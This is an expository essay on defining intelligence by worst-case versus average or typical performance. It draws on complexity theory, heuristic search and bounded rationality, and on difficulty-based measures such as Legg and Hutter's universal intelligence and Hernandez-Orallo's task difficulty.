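# Defining intelligence by the problems a system solves in practice or by its worst-case performance

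## Worst-case, average-case and typical-case difficulty

Anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems has to decide whether to count what a system solves in practice or only what it can guarantee on every input. Computational complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory a task requires, usually rate a method by the input on which it does worst. People do not meet that standard, and neither do most machines that seem intelligent. A good doctor misses some cases, and a route planner that finds short routes through real cities may do badly on a map designed to defeat it. Whether such failures count against the doctor or the planner depends on how one defines difficulty. Complexity theorists have developed several measures of it, which can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

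### Problems, instances and running time

In this field, a problem is a general task, such as sorting a list, and an instance is one particular input, such as the list 7, 2, 9. Every instance has a size, usually written n, such as the number of items in a list or digits in a number. Running time is the number of elementary steps a method takes, and theorists care less about the count for any one instance than about how the count grows with n.

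Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n (polynomial time), and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is a number with 31 digits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. For the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors, the fastest known method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps. The division between efficient and inefficient is crude, since a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Aaronson grants this but defends the convention because, empirically, such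 methods rarely turn up.

P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they are hard to find. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, takes moments to verify. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is NP-complete, and so is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard problem has an efficient method.

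NP-hardness is a worst-case property. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) gives the standard definition: the worst-case complexity of a method at size n is its longest running time over all instances of size n or less. If a problem is NP-hard, then unless P equals NP, every method for it is slow or wrong on some instances. NP-hardness doesn't determine how many such instances there are or whether any arise in practice.

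### Quicksort on a million items

Even for a simple task like sorting, the worst input can be much harder than an ordinary one. Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item as the pivot, comparing every other item with it, and splitting the rest into a pile of smaller items and a pile of larger ones. It then treats each pile the same way. If the pivot is always the first item and the list is already in order, the pivot is the smallest item, so one pile is empty and n − 1 comparisons have removed only one item from the task. The next pass takes n − 2 comparisons and again removes one item. The total is n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about n²/2.

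On a list of n items in random order, quicksort makes about 2n ln n comparisons on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. Two items that end up d places apart in the sorted list are compared only if one of them becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them does, because a pivot between them sends them to different piles. The two items and those between them number d + 1, and each is equally likely to become a pivot first, so the chance of a comparison is 2/(d + 1). Adding these chances over all pairs gives the average.

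For a million items, the worst case takes 500 billion comparisons and the random case about 27.6 million, a ratio of about 18,000. (The formula drops some smaller terms, and the exact average is nearer 25 million.) At a billion comparisons a second, the worst list takes more than eight minutes and a random one about 0.03 seconds.

Merge sort, a rival method, never needs more than about 20 million comparisons for a list of this length, whatever its order, so it is better than quicksort by the worst-case measure. Yet programmers often prefer quicksort, and the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that it is usually faster despite its poorer guarantee. Even on random lists, counting comparisons does not show which method is faster, because the count omits work such as moving items in memory, which theorists commonly set aside as constant factors.

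The figure of 27.6 million is also correct only if every order of the list is equally likely. Real lists often arrive partly sorted, and some practical sorting programs exploit this. But a nearly sorted list is close to the worst input for a quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot. The same program can therefore be fast on average for lists from one source and very slow on average for lists from another. Picking the pivot at random removes this particular weakness.

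### What "efficient on average" means

A problem's average difficulty depends on how likely each input is, so a theory of average difficulty has to make those probabilities part of the problem. Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986) does this by pairing a problem with a probability distribution over its instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) calls such a pair a distributional problem. For example, sorting lists whose orders are all equally likely and sorting lists that are nearly in order are two different distributional problems.

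Polynomial expected running time is a poor test of whether a method is efficient for such a pair, because squaring the running time can make the expectation exponential. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives the example of a method that takes n steps on almost every input but 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them. The rare inputs add 2ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 1 to the expectation, which is therefore about n + 1. If the running time is squared, the ordinary inputs take n² steps, but the rare ones take 2²ⁿ and add 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the expectation. At n = 50, the expected time rises from about 51 steps to more than a thousand trillion, almost all of it from about one input in a thousand trillion.

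Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that moving a program from one model of computer to another can square its running time, and so can passing its output to a second program that takes quadratic time. Theorists want an efficient method to remain efficient after either change. In the worst-case theory it does, because "efficient" means running in polynomial time, and the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial.

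A polynomial median running time stays polynomial when every running time is squared, but the median does not reflect how slow a method is on its slowest inputs. A method that takes n² steps on two thirds of its inputs and 2ⁿ on the rest has a median of n², and Bogdanov and Trevisan reasonably refuse to call it typically efficient. Using the 99th percentile instead would only replace one arbitrary threshold with another.

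Levin's repair allows a method to take very long on some inputs, provided that longer running times occur on rarer inputs. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan use, there must be a polynomial p and a constant c > 0 such that, for every size n and every time T, the probability that the method runs for T steps or more is at most p(n)/Tᶜ. An equivalent condition is that the average of some small power of the running time, such as its square root, is polynomial. Impagliazzo's example meets this condition both before and after its running time is squared. After squaring, the slow inputs take 2²ⁿ steps. The square root of that is 2ⁿ, which, multiplied by the inputs' probability of 2⁻ⁿ, adds only 1 to the average.

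A third version, perhaps the easiest to picture, stops the method when a time limit runs out. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that Levin's condition holds exactly when some method, given a tolerated failure rate δ, runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, never gives a wrong answer, and reports "don't know" with probability at most δ. They distinguish this from a weaker notion, under which the method always answers but may be wrong on a few inputs. Impagliazzo left open whether the two notions agree on when all of NP is easy on average.

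He also gave what he thought was a better reason for Levin's definition than its good behaviour under squaring. If instances that take the solver more than T steps are correspondingly rare, then anyone who looks for one by random sampling needs comparable effort to find it. Levin likened random NP problems to "fair games" between those who supply questions and those who supply answers. Impagliazzo imagined a world called Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every distribution that an efficient process can generate. Hard instances exist in Heuristica but are hard to find, so a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day.

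Most experts doubt that the real world is Heuristica, but nobody has proved that it isn't. Aaronson argues that the complaint that complexity theory deals only with a few pathological inputs has become much less accurate since the 1980s, largely because of cryptography. A code is useless if most keys are easy to break, so cryptographers need problems that are hard almost all the time, and almost all theorists believe that NP contains some. Researchers have proved that random instances of a few problems, such as computing discrete logarithms, are as hard as the hardest ones, but nobody has proved this for any NP-complete problem. Aaronson thinks that moving to average-case complexity would not change his philosophical conclusions much, but he adds in a note that it would require a way to define reasonable distributions, and that "the types of instances that normally arise in practice" are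 hard to pin down.

Under some distributions, a problem is as hard on average as it is in the worst case. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a theorem, due to Levin and later proved another way by Li and Vitányi, about a distribution that gives more weight to inputs with short descriptions. An input's weight halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that produces it (the length of that program is the input's Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose a fast method for some decidable yes-or-no problem errs at size n. Then "the first input of size n on which this method errs" is a short description of an input, so that input has weight greater than 1/n³ once n is large. A fast method whose error rate stays below 1/n³ can therefore err at only finitely many sizes, and a programmer can correct those errors by hand. Doing well enough on average under this distribution thus amounts to solving the problem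 on every input. For this reason, the theory is mostly limited to distributions that an efficient process can generate, which arguably include any that occur in nature.

### Typical is not the same as average

People who say that a method "works in practice" often mean that it works on most instances, however badly it does on the others. This is a looser condition than Levin's. Gilman and colleagues formalize it as generic-case complexity. A set of instances is generic if its share of all instances up to size n tends to 1 as n grows. A problem is generically easy if some method that never gives a wrong answer solves a generic set of its instances in polynomial time.

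Their leading example is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, the task of maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time. Khachiyan later found a method guaranteed to run in polynomial time, but people kept using simplex because the bad inputs do not seem to come up in practice.

If an algorithm is fast on average in Levin's sense, with all instances of a given size equally likely, then it is fast on a generic set. The converse is false, and Gurevich remarked in *Average Case Completeness* (1991) that algorithms which almost always run in polynomial time are often slow by Levin's standard. Consider a method that takes n² steps except on one instance in n, where it takes 2ⁿ. The share of bad instances shrinks towards zero, so the method is fast on a generic set. But its average running time grows exponentially,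 even if each running time is first raised to a fixed positive power, however small. At n = 1,000, the method would solve 999 instances in 1,000 quickly and take longer than the age of the universe on the other.

Typical-case results can also be less useful than they seem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no method solves it for all programs. Gilman and colleagues nevertheless report a proof that it is generically easy for one simple kind of machine, whose memory is a tape with a left-hand end. The method runs the program until it first repeats an internal state. It answers yes if the program has halted by then, answers no if the program has run off the end of the tape and crashed, and otherwise gives no answer. Half of all programs step left at once and crash. The rest move left and right as if by coin toss, and as programs grow larger, the share that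 runs off the end before repeating a state tends to 1. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't help with any program a person would bother to write, because a program picked at random is nearly always useless. Their method for a restricted form of satisfiability is just as limited, because it only looks for one small contradictory set of clauses and never finds a satisfying assignment. Counting all instances equally is itself a choice of distribution, and often a bad guide to the instances people care about.

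### Two scores for a system

The same contrast applies to assessing whole systems as well as to running time. Defining intelligence by problem-solving requires choosing a score, a set of problems and a resource budget, meaning the time, memory, data and tools that the system may use. Let S be the set of instances and let s(x) be the mark, from 0 to 1, that a system earns on instance x within the budget. One possible score is the lowest mark on any instance in S. Another is the average mark, weighted by a distribution D that gives the probability of each instance coming up. The table applies both scores to sorting lists of a million items, with a mark of 1 for a list sorted within the budget and 0 otherwise.

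| | Minimum over all instances | Expectation over a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | min s(x), for x in S | sum of D(x) · s(x), for x in S |
| Quicksort, random lists, 1 billion comparisons | 0 | almost 1 |
| Quicksort, lists already in order, 1 billion comparisons | 0 | 0 |
| Quicksort, random lists, 1 trillion comparisons | 1 | 1 |
| Merge sort, any lists, 1 billion comparisons | 1 | 1 |

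The main advantage of a worst-case score, the minimum over all instances, is that it requires no assumption about how often each instance occurs. The drawback is that one unusual instance can determine the score, however well the system does on the rest. The score also becomes useless if the time limit is fixed but instances can be any size, because some instance will be too long for any system to read, and every system will score 0. Complexity theorists avoid this by letting the time limit grow with the instance size n, as in "polynomial time". Someone rating a person or a machine with a fixed lifetime has to cap the instance size instead.

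The expectation penalizes shortcuts less than the worst case does, but it is only as good as D, and the second and third rows of the table show how much it can change when the supply of lists changes. A typical-case score would replace the average with the share of instances on which the system does well enough. The two scores are usually close when the score on each instance stays between 0 and 1, but they can differ widely when a failure loses much more than a success gains. A driver who gains 1 on each of 999,999 trips and loses 10 million on the next has a nearly perfect typical-case score but an average of about minus 9.

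## The case for intelligence as good heuristics

People plan routes, draw up timetables and play chess, although nobody knows a method that solves every instance of these tasks quickly. They rely on heuristics, shortcuts that often give a good answer fast but don't guarantee one. Several philosophers and AI researchers think using heuristics well is a large part of intelligence, or even all of it. If they are right, failures on rare or contrived inputs matter little in judging how intelligent a system is.

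### Keeping the search small

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, made the classic statement of this view in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that people and computers solve problems by producing candidate solutions and changing them step by step until one passes a test. In chess the test is easy, since anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate. But nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try out moves and estimate, sometimes wrongly, where they lead.

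If every position in a game allows B moves, the number of possible continuations D moves ahead is Bᴰ, which grows exponentially with D. With 30 moves available at each step, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million continuations. A player who considers only the three most promising moves each time has 729. Newell and Simon thought strong chess players work this way. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters saved effort mainly by considering very few moves at each point, which they could do because they recognized something like 50,000 patterns on the board and knew how to respond to each.

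Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence. A problem is hard if someone who knew less about it would need a lot of search to solve it. Someone who doesn't know algebra could solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 18 by trying numbers until one worked. Someone who does know algebra subtracts 2x and then 3 from both sides, divides by 5, and gets x = 3 without searching.

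Newell and Simon's most striking example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. The remaining 62 squares cannot be covered by 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. Showing this by trying every arrangement would take enormous patience, but there is a shorter argument. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. They would have rated highly any program that found this argument, though they admitted that such a program might only have moved its search from arrangements of dominoes to ways of describing the board.

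They also recognized two limits. First, being selective usually postpones the explosion without preventing it. Three moves at each step still give about 3.5 billion end points after 20 steps. Second, heuristics only help where solutions follow some pattern that the searcher can detect. If solutions are scattered at random, no system can beat blind search except by luck, so on this account problems without usable structure don't test intelligence, however hard they are.

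### Stopping at a good enough answer

A searcher can also save effort by accepting a satisfactory solution instead of looking for the best one. Simon called this satisficing, and *Bounded Rationality, Heuristics, Computational Complexity, and Artificial Intelligence* gives his rule as "Search till a satisfactory solution is found." He had argued since the 1950s that economists credited people with impossible powers of calculation. A wide range of theories of effective behaviour have since dropped the assumption of perfect rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses that term for them.

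Settling for a good option instead of the best can greatly shorten a search. Suppose someone looking for a flat will take the first one that is better than 90% of those on the market, and sees flats in random order. She will view about ten on average, whether the city has a thousand flats or a million. To be sure of finding the best flat, she would have to view them all. If she accepts only a flat in the top 1%, the average rises to about 100, again regardless of the city's size.

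Satisficing works for finding a flat because good enough flats are common. But if only one of a lock's million settings opens it, no other setting will do, and a thief who tries them one by one will need about half a million attempts on average. Satisficing therefore makes a task easier only if the person can accept a less than perfect answer and such answers are not too rare.

### Why nobody reasons perfectly

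Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all. Philosophers had usually assumed an ideal believer, who draws every useful conclusion from her beliefs and removes every contradiction among them. Cherniak objected that no human comes close, because people have limited time and mental capacity. He called this the "finitary predicament" and pointed out that even a creature with the resources of an entire galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe would be in it.

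An ideal reasoner would find most of mathematics trivial. Many people have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of arithmetic, but they haven't found out. Nobody takes this as a sign that mathematicians don't really believe the axioms.

Cherniak also rejected the opposite extreme, that a believer need not reason at all. Someone standing below a dam might want to live and believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If she never drew conclusions from beliefs like these, ascribing them to her would be pointless, because they would not help anyone predict what she does. Cherniak's minimal standard is that a believer makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to her.

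Choosing which inferences to attempt matters as much as getting them right. Cherniak describes a "heuristic imbecile" who starts from a statement p and deduces "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. Every step is valid, but he thinks a creature that reasoned only like this could not have beliefs. He adds that even trying to meet the ideal standard would be irrational, since a creature that wants to survive has better uses for its time than checking everything it believes.

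In the mid-1980s, Cherniak strengthened this argument with complexity theory. Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* had shown in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to deciding whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true no matter which of its basic statements are true. A conclusion follows from a set of beliefs exactly when "if all these beliefs are true, so is the conclusion" is a tautology. A reasoner who could always tell quickly whether a conclusion follows, even in this simple logic, could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

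The textbook method is to write out a truth table, with one row for every combination of true and false. With 100 basic statements, the table has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, and a computer checking a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Better methods handle many sets of 100 statements easily, but no known method stays fast on every set as the sets grow. Cherniak concluded that a workable mind must use procedures that are fast but incomplete or sometimes wrong. On this view, people make some errors because their minds use procedures fast enough to reach conclusions in time to act on them.

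### Solving one case at a time

Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has spent decades building a reasoning system called NARS, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources (reported in Xu, 2024, *What is Meant by AGI?*). "Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "finite". A pocket calculator is finite, but it has all the time and knowledge its sums require. Wang means systems that keep meeting problems for which they have too little of both.

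Complexity theorists rate a single method on all instances of a problem, but Wang argues that a mind doesn't need one method per problem and often has no ready-made algorithm. Someone drawing up a seating plan for a wedding uses what she remembers about the guests, for as long as she can spare, rather than running a seating algorithm. Next week she might seat the same people differently because she has learned something or has less time. Wang calls this case-by-case problem solving, and accepts that it makes a system less predictable in return for flexibility. If he is right, a given mind may have no fixed running time for "the seating problem", because how long it works depends on what else it has to do and what it has learned.

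Complexity theory still applies to minds and machines, however. Suppose someone copied NARS, which is a computer program, in its present state and gave each copy a different instance of an NP-hard problem, with a time limit that grows as a fixed power of the instance's size. The copies would all be using the same method, so unless P equals NP, some of them would fail. But Wang's account gives a reason to think those failures need not be strong evidence about the system's skill on the cases it meets.

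### From the need for heuristics to a definition

Aaronson has made a related point about machines. In a passage that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes, he observes that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. Robots that wanted to defeat humanity wouldn't have to solve every NP problem efficiently. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution. Aaronson was describing what it would take to outdo people, and he did not offer this as a definition of intelligence. To get a definition, one needs a longer argument, which might run as follows:

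1. Every mind has limited time, memory and knowledge.
2. Many of the tasks that minds face, such as deduction and planning, have instances that no method can solve within those limits.
3. So every mind relies on methods that fail on some instances.
4. A worst-case score gives all such minds the same bottom mark, although some are plainly more intelligent than others.
5. What makes some minds more intelligent is that their heuristics do better on the instances they meet.

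Conclusion: intelligence consists in having heuristics that do well, within limited resources, on the instances one meets.

The inference from hard tasks to heuristics has critics. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) call explanations that rely on it "dysfunctional". Even if the inference is sound, the fact that minds must use heuristics doesn't show that intelligence consists in having good ones. Marathon runners have to sweat, but that doesn't make sweating what running ability consists in. The conclusion depends on the claim that better heuristics are what make one mind more intelligent than another, which needs separate support.

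Ordinary usage gives this view some support. When people call one chess player or doctor cleverer than another, they usually mean that she does better on the positions or patients she actually encounters. They don't generally think less of a doctor because someone could construct a case to fool her. But in some cases, good heuristics and intelligence don't seem to go together.

Few people would call a route planner intelligent, even if it does well in every city on Earth. The definition could exclude it by requiring good heuristics across many kinds of problems, but this would not satisfy Xu. He counts a brute-force search algorithm as not intelligent at all, however good it is at complex problems, because it cannot learn. By the same reasoning, a program with excellent but fixed heuristics for a thousand tasks would owe its success to its programmers' intelligence.

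Xu says that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but not during later testing. That seems too strict. A patient who can no longer form lasting memories may still reason well through an unfamiliar puzzle, and it would be odd to deny that this takes intelligence. But a defender of heuristics should still accept that learning matters, because shortcuts are good only for certain instances, and the instances a system meets can change. A taxi driver who knows every back street in Lisbon loses most of that advantage in Osaka. If intelligence were simply success on the instances one meets, she would have become less intelligent by moving. It is more natural to judge her by how quickly she learns her way around, as Wang's definition suggests. The heuristics that matter most would then be the ones she uses to find new heuristics.

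The chessboard puzzle raises a different difficulty, because the argument from colours is a proof, not a heuristic. Much of what people admire as intelligence is finding methods that always work, such as merge sort. A defender can reply that people find proofs by using heuristics such as trial, analogy and guesswork. That is probably true, but the definition then describes how intelligent systems reach their results, so it does not help someone who rates systems only by those results.

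"Good" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the results a system gets or to how little search it needs to get them. Newell and Simon doubted that chess programs would succeed by brute force, although they knew of no theoretical reason why they couldn't. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining around 200 million positions a second. The machine won the match, but Kasparov needed far less search to find each good move. The definition can't be used to rank them until someone specifies the resources each may use. If both had been limited to 100 positions per move, Kasparov would surely have won.

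The first four steps of the argument therefore support the more modest conclusion that a definition of intelligence that fits real minds can't demand success on every instance. They don't settle whether learning, breadth or economy should also count, or establish that a simple success rate should replace the worst case as the standard. Cherniak gives a reason to doubt that it should. Suppose a trumpeter has in mind both that she is practising and that her practising always annoys her landlord. Cherniak considers it a serious lapse if she fails to conclude that he will be annoyed now, but no lapse at all if she fails to make an inference that would take longer than the universe will last. Two reasoners might each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, one missing the ten hardest and the other the ten easiest. Their success rates are equal, but most people would suspect that something was wrong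 with the second.

### An attempt to turn the view into a measure

In the mid-2010s, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over a proposal to measure intelligence as performance over a distribution of problems. The contributor who proposed it built on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and described general intelligence roughly as the ability to solve the average problem efficiently, with more weight given to problems that a short program can generate.

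The proposer wanted the measure in order to argue that designing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from scratch is infeasible. If every program has an intelligence score, then designing AGI means searching the space of programs for one with a high score. The proposer conjectured that this search takes time exponential in the length of the program, even though the finished program would run efficiently. If so, engineers would have to copy the hard parts from the human brain. On this theory, evolution succeeded through luck so improbable that it would be expected only somewhere in an infinite universe.

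Another contributor replied that even a proof that finding the best program is NP-hard would not show that finding a good one is, because good approximate solutions to some NP-hard optimization problems are easy to find. Engineers who settled for a good program would be satisficing, in Simon's sense. The proposer mostly agreed, but thought such a proof would still be some evidence that AGI is infeasible to design. A third contributor pointed out that, for many problems, getting within a certain distance of the best answer is also intractable if P and NP differ. The question remained unsettled because nobody in the discussion showed which kind of problem the search for AGI is.

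One critic raised a more basic objection to the choice of problems, arguing that average difficulty over "natural" problems is what matters for AGI and that nobody understands well what makes a distribution natural. The critic gave the example of a string of bits from a strong cipher with a randomly chosen key. A short, fast program produces the string, so the proposed weighting treats it as simple, but predicting the next bit would mean breaking the cipher, which presumably no efficient system can do. The theorem about short descriptions that Bogdanov and Trevisan present lends this worry some support, because under a similar weighting, doing well enough on average is as hard as solving every instance. Unlike that weighting, the proposer's also penalizes slow programs, but this doesn't help because ciphers run quickly.

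The proposer answered with an analogy to an exam. If some questions are impossible, every candidate gets zero on them, and the ranking depends on the rest. For example, if impossible questions carry 90 of 100 marks and two candidates earn 80% and 40% of the remaining marks, they score 8 and 4, and the better candidate still comes first. The critic, however, was concerned with building a system, and argued that guaranteeing performance over such a set of problems would require impractical resources. The critic therefore preferred a theory that removes intractable problems or gives them less weight. The proposer replied that the measure compares systems by degree and requires no guarantees.

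The exam analogy works as a point about ranking only because its proposer gave each question its own time limit. A person or a robot has to divide limited time among all its problems. If two candidates are equally good at the solvable questions, but one spends most of the exam on the impossible ones, that candidate will come second. Impossible problems can then affect the ranking, because candidates who recognize early that a question is hopeless have more time for the solvable ones.

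## Definitions that score systems by task difficulty

Several researchers have proposed ways to score a system with a single number based on the difficulty of the problems it solves. Their scores average over many tasks instead of requiring success on every one, so they measure expected rather than worst-case performance. But the researchers disagree about what makes a task difficult and how much easy tasks should count, and those choices can determine which of two systems scores higher.

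### Universal intelligence

The measure behind the LessWrong proposal is the best known of these. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed many informal definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in a set E.

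The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. The environment, μ, returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar each time it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results can learn a better guess.

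V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

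Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. An agent that expects 10 will do better on average if simple patterns carry more weight.

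This weighting has a large effect on scores. Suppose there are three environments, with programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two scores about 0.113, which is higher than the score of about 0.095 for an agent that earns 0.5 in the simplest and 1 in both of the others. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the full measure has the same bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but performance in the few with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score.

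A high score does not guarantee good performance in any particular environment. A worst-case version of the measure would be useless, however, because every agent's minimum score is 0. E includes an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does, which Leike and Hutter (2015) call "hell" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. They welcome this result because they want to measure general intelligence. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it to the new rules.

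The formula doesn't depend on how long the agent takes to choose an action. Legg and Hutter considered definitions that mention limited resources, including Wang's, and called this condition "either superfluous, or wrong." They argued that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition needn't mention them. If a new kind of computer escaped those limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also pointed out that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person merely because its brain is smaller.

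The claim that limits are superfluous is doubtful, because in this framework the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. An agent that thinks for a billion years before each move can therefore outscore one that answers at once, even though it would be useless. Stating physical limits would be unnecessary only if the environment kept changing while the agent thought.

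### Difficulty as the cost of finding a solution

Legg and Hutter deliberately weight environments by complexity, not difficulty. In their example, an environment has an intricate structure and so takes a long program to describe, but no agent can fail in it because it pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They suggest it is more natural to consider a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

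Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, develops a measure along these lines. The tester first decides how good is good enough. A policy, meaning a method that an agent could follow, is acceptable if its average result over the task's instances is at least 1 − ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, where ε is the tolerance. The task's difficulty is then the smallest value of

L + log₂ S

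among all acceptable policies. L is the length of the policy's program in bits, and S is the number of steps it can be expected to take per trial. This is a version of a quantity called Kt, which Levin introduced in the 1970s.

The logarithm comes from imagining a search by someone who knows nothing about the task and tries every program, starting with the shortest. To reach a program of L bits, they would try about 2ᴸ programs, and running each for S steps would take about 2ᴸ × S steps in total. The difficulty is the binary logarithm of that number, L + log₂ S, so each additional unit of difficulty doubles the number of steps. For example, a solution that is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30, which corresponds to about a billion steps of searching.

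Hernández-Orallo's main example is a task given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. The dots vary in size, so the darker panel isn't always the one with more dots. A program could count the dots, but he also tried one that just picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It was right 86.75% of the time with 100 points per panel, 84.95% with 50, 74.6% with 10 and 57.5% with one.

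The task's difficulty is undefined until someone sets a standard for success. Many animal studies use 80%, which the 50-point version meets but the 10-point version doesn't. With a standard of 70%, the 10-point version would also pass. It takes about a fifth as many steps, so the computational effort of solving the task this way would fall by log₂ 5, or about 2.3 units.

The sampling program will also usually pick the wrong panel when one has five half-sized dots and the other has three full-sized ones, because the three cover more than twice the area. Hernández-Orallo accepts this. He averages over instances, so an acceptable policy can fail terribly on a few of them if it does well on many others. His difficulty scale therefore applies to heuristics as much as to methods that always work.

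He also drops the assumption that a task stays fixed while the agent is thinking, and he gives his tasks time limits. In a reaction-time test, a program that checks for the signal a million times a second scores almost perfectly. One that checks ten times a second still does reasonably well with far less computation, so it may have the lower value of L + log₂ S if the tolerance is large.

Rating the difficulty of a single instance is harder than rating that of a whole task. The divisions 6/3 and 1252/626 both come to 2, so if either were the only question in a test, the simplest solution would be a program that prints 2. The second is harder only as part of a larger task that includes many divisions. Hernández-Orallo suggests finding the simplest policy for the whole task at every level of tolerance, from lax to strict, and rating an instance by the simplest of these policies that handles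 it. The letter series "aaaaaaa" is rated easy because even a crude program for continuing series gets it right, while "aacaeag" needs a fuller program. The hard instances of a task are then the exceptions that good general shortcuts miss. Some instances have no rating because none of the simplest policies handles them.

His earlier C-Test used Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series given to people. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and its next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and its next letter is g, because it alternates between a sequence that runs backwards through the alphabet and one that moves forward two letters at a time. Legg and Hutter report that the results for people were intuitively reasonable.

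### Capability and generality

Once tasks have difficulty ratings, a tester can plot a system's success rate at each level of difficulty and summarize the curve with two numbers, capability and generality. Capability is the level of difficulty the system can reach, and one way to measure it is the area under the curve. Generality is how consistently the system solves tasks up to that level. A perfectly general system of modest capability succeeds at everything up to some level and fails at everything beyond it. A system that solves some very hard tasks but misses some very easy ones is less general, even if its capability is higher.

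Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with the same number of tasks at each. System A solves every task up to level 5 and none above it. System B solves 60% of the tasks at every level. The table ranks them by four rules.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all levels | 50% | 60% | B |
| Highest level passed at 50% | 5 | 10 | B |
| Highest level passed at 80% | 5 | none | A |
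| Average, with each level counting half as much as the one below | 97% | 60% | A |

Raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% reverses the ranking of the two systems, and so does switching from equal weights to weights that halve at each level, in the style of Legg and Hutter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has to make the same choice of pass mark for the "time horizons" it reports.

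B has the higher capability, with an area of 6 against 5, but A has the higher generality. One way to measure the difference in generality is to suppose that each system has a breaking point and treat its curve as the chance that it has not yet broken at a given level. A always breaks just after level 5, so its breaking point does not vary. B breaks at the start 40% of the time and otherwise lasts through all ten levels, so its breaking point has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of about 4.9.

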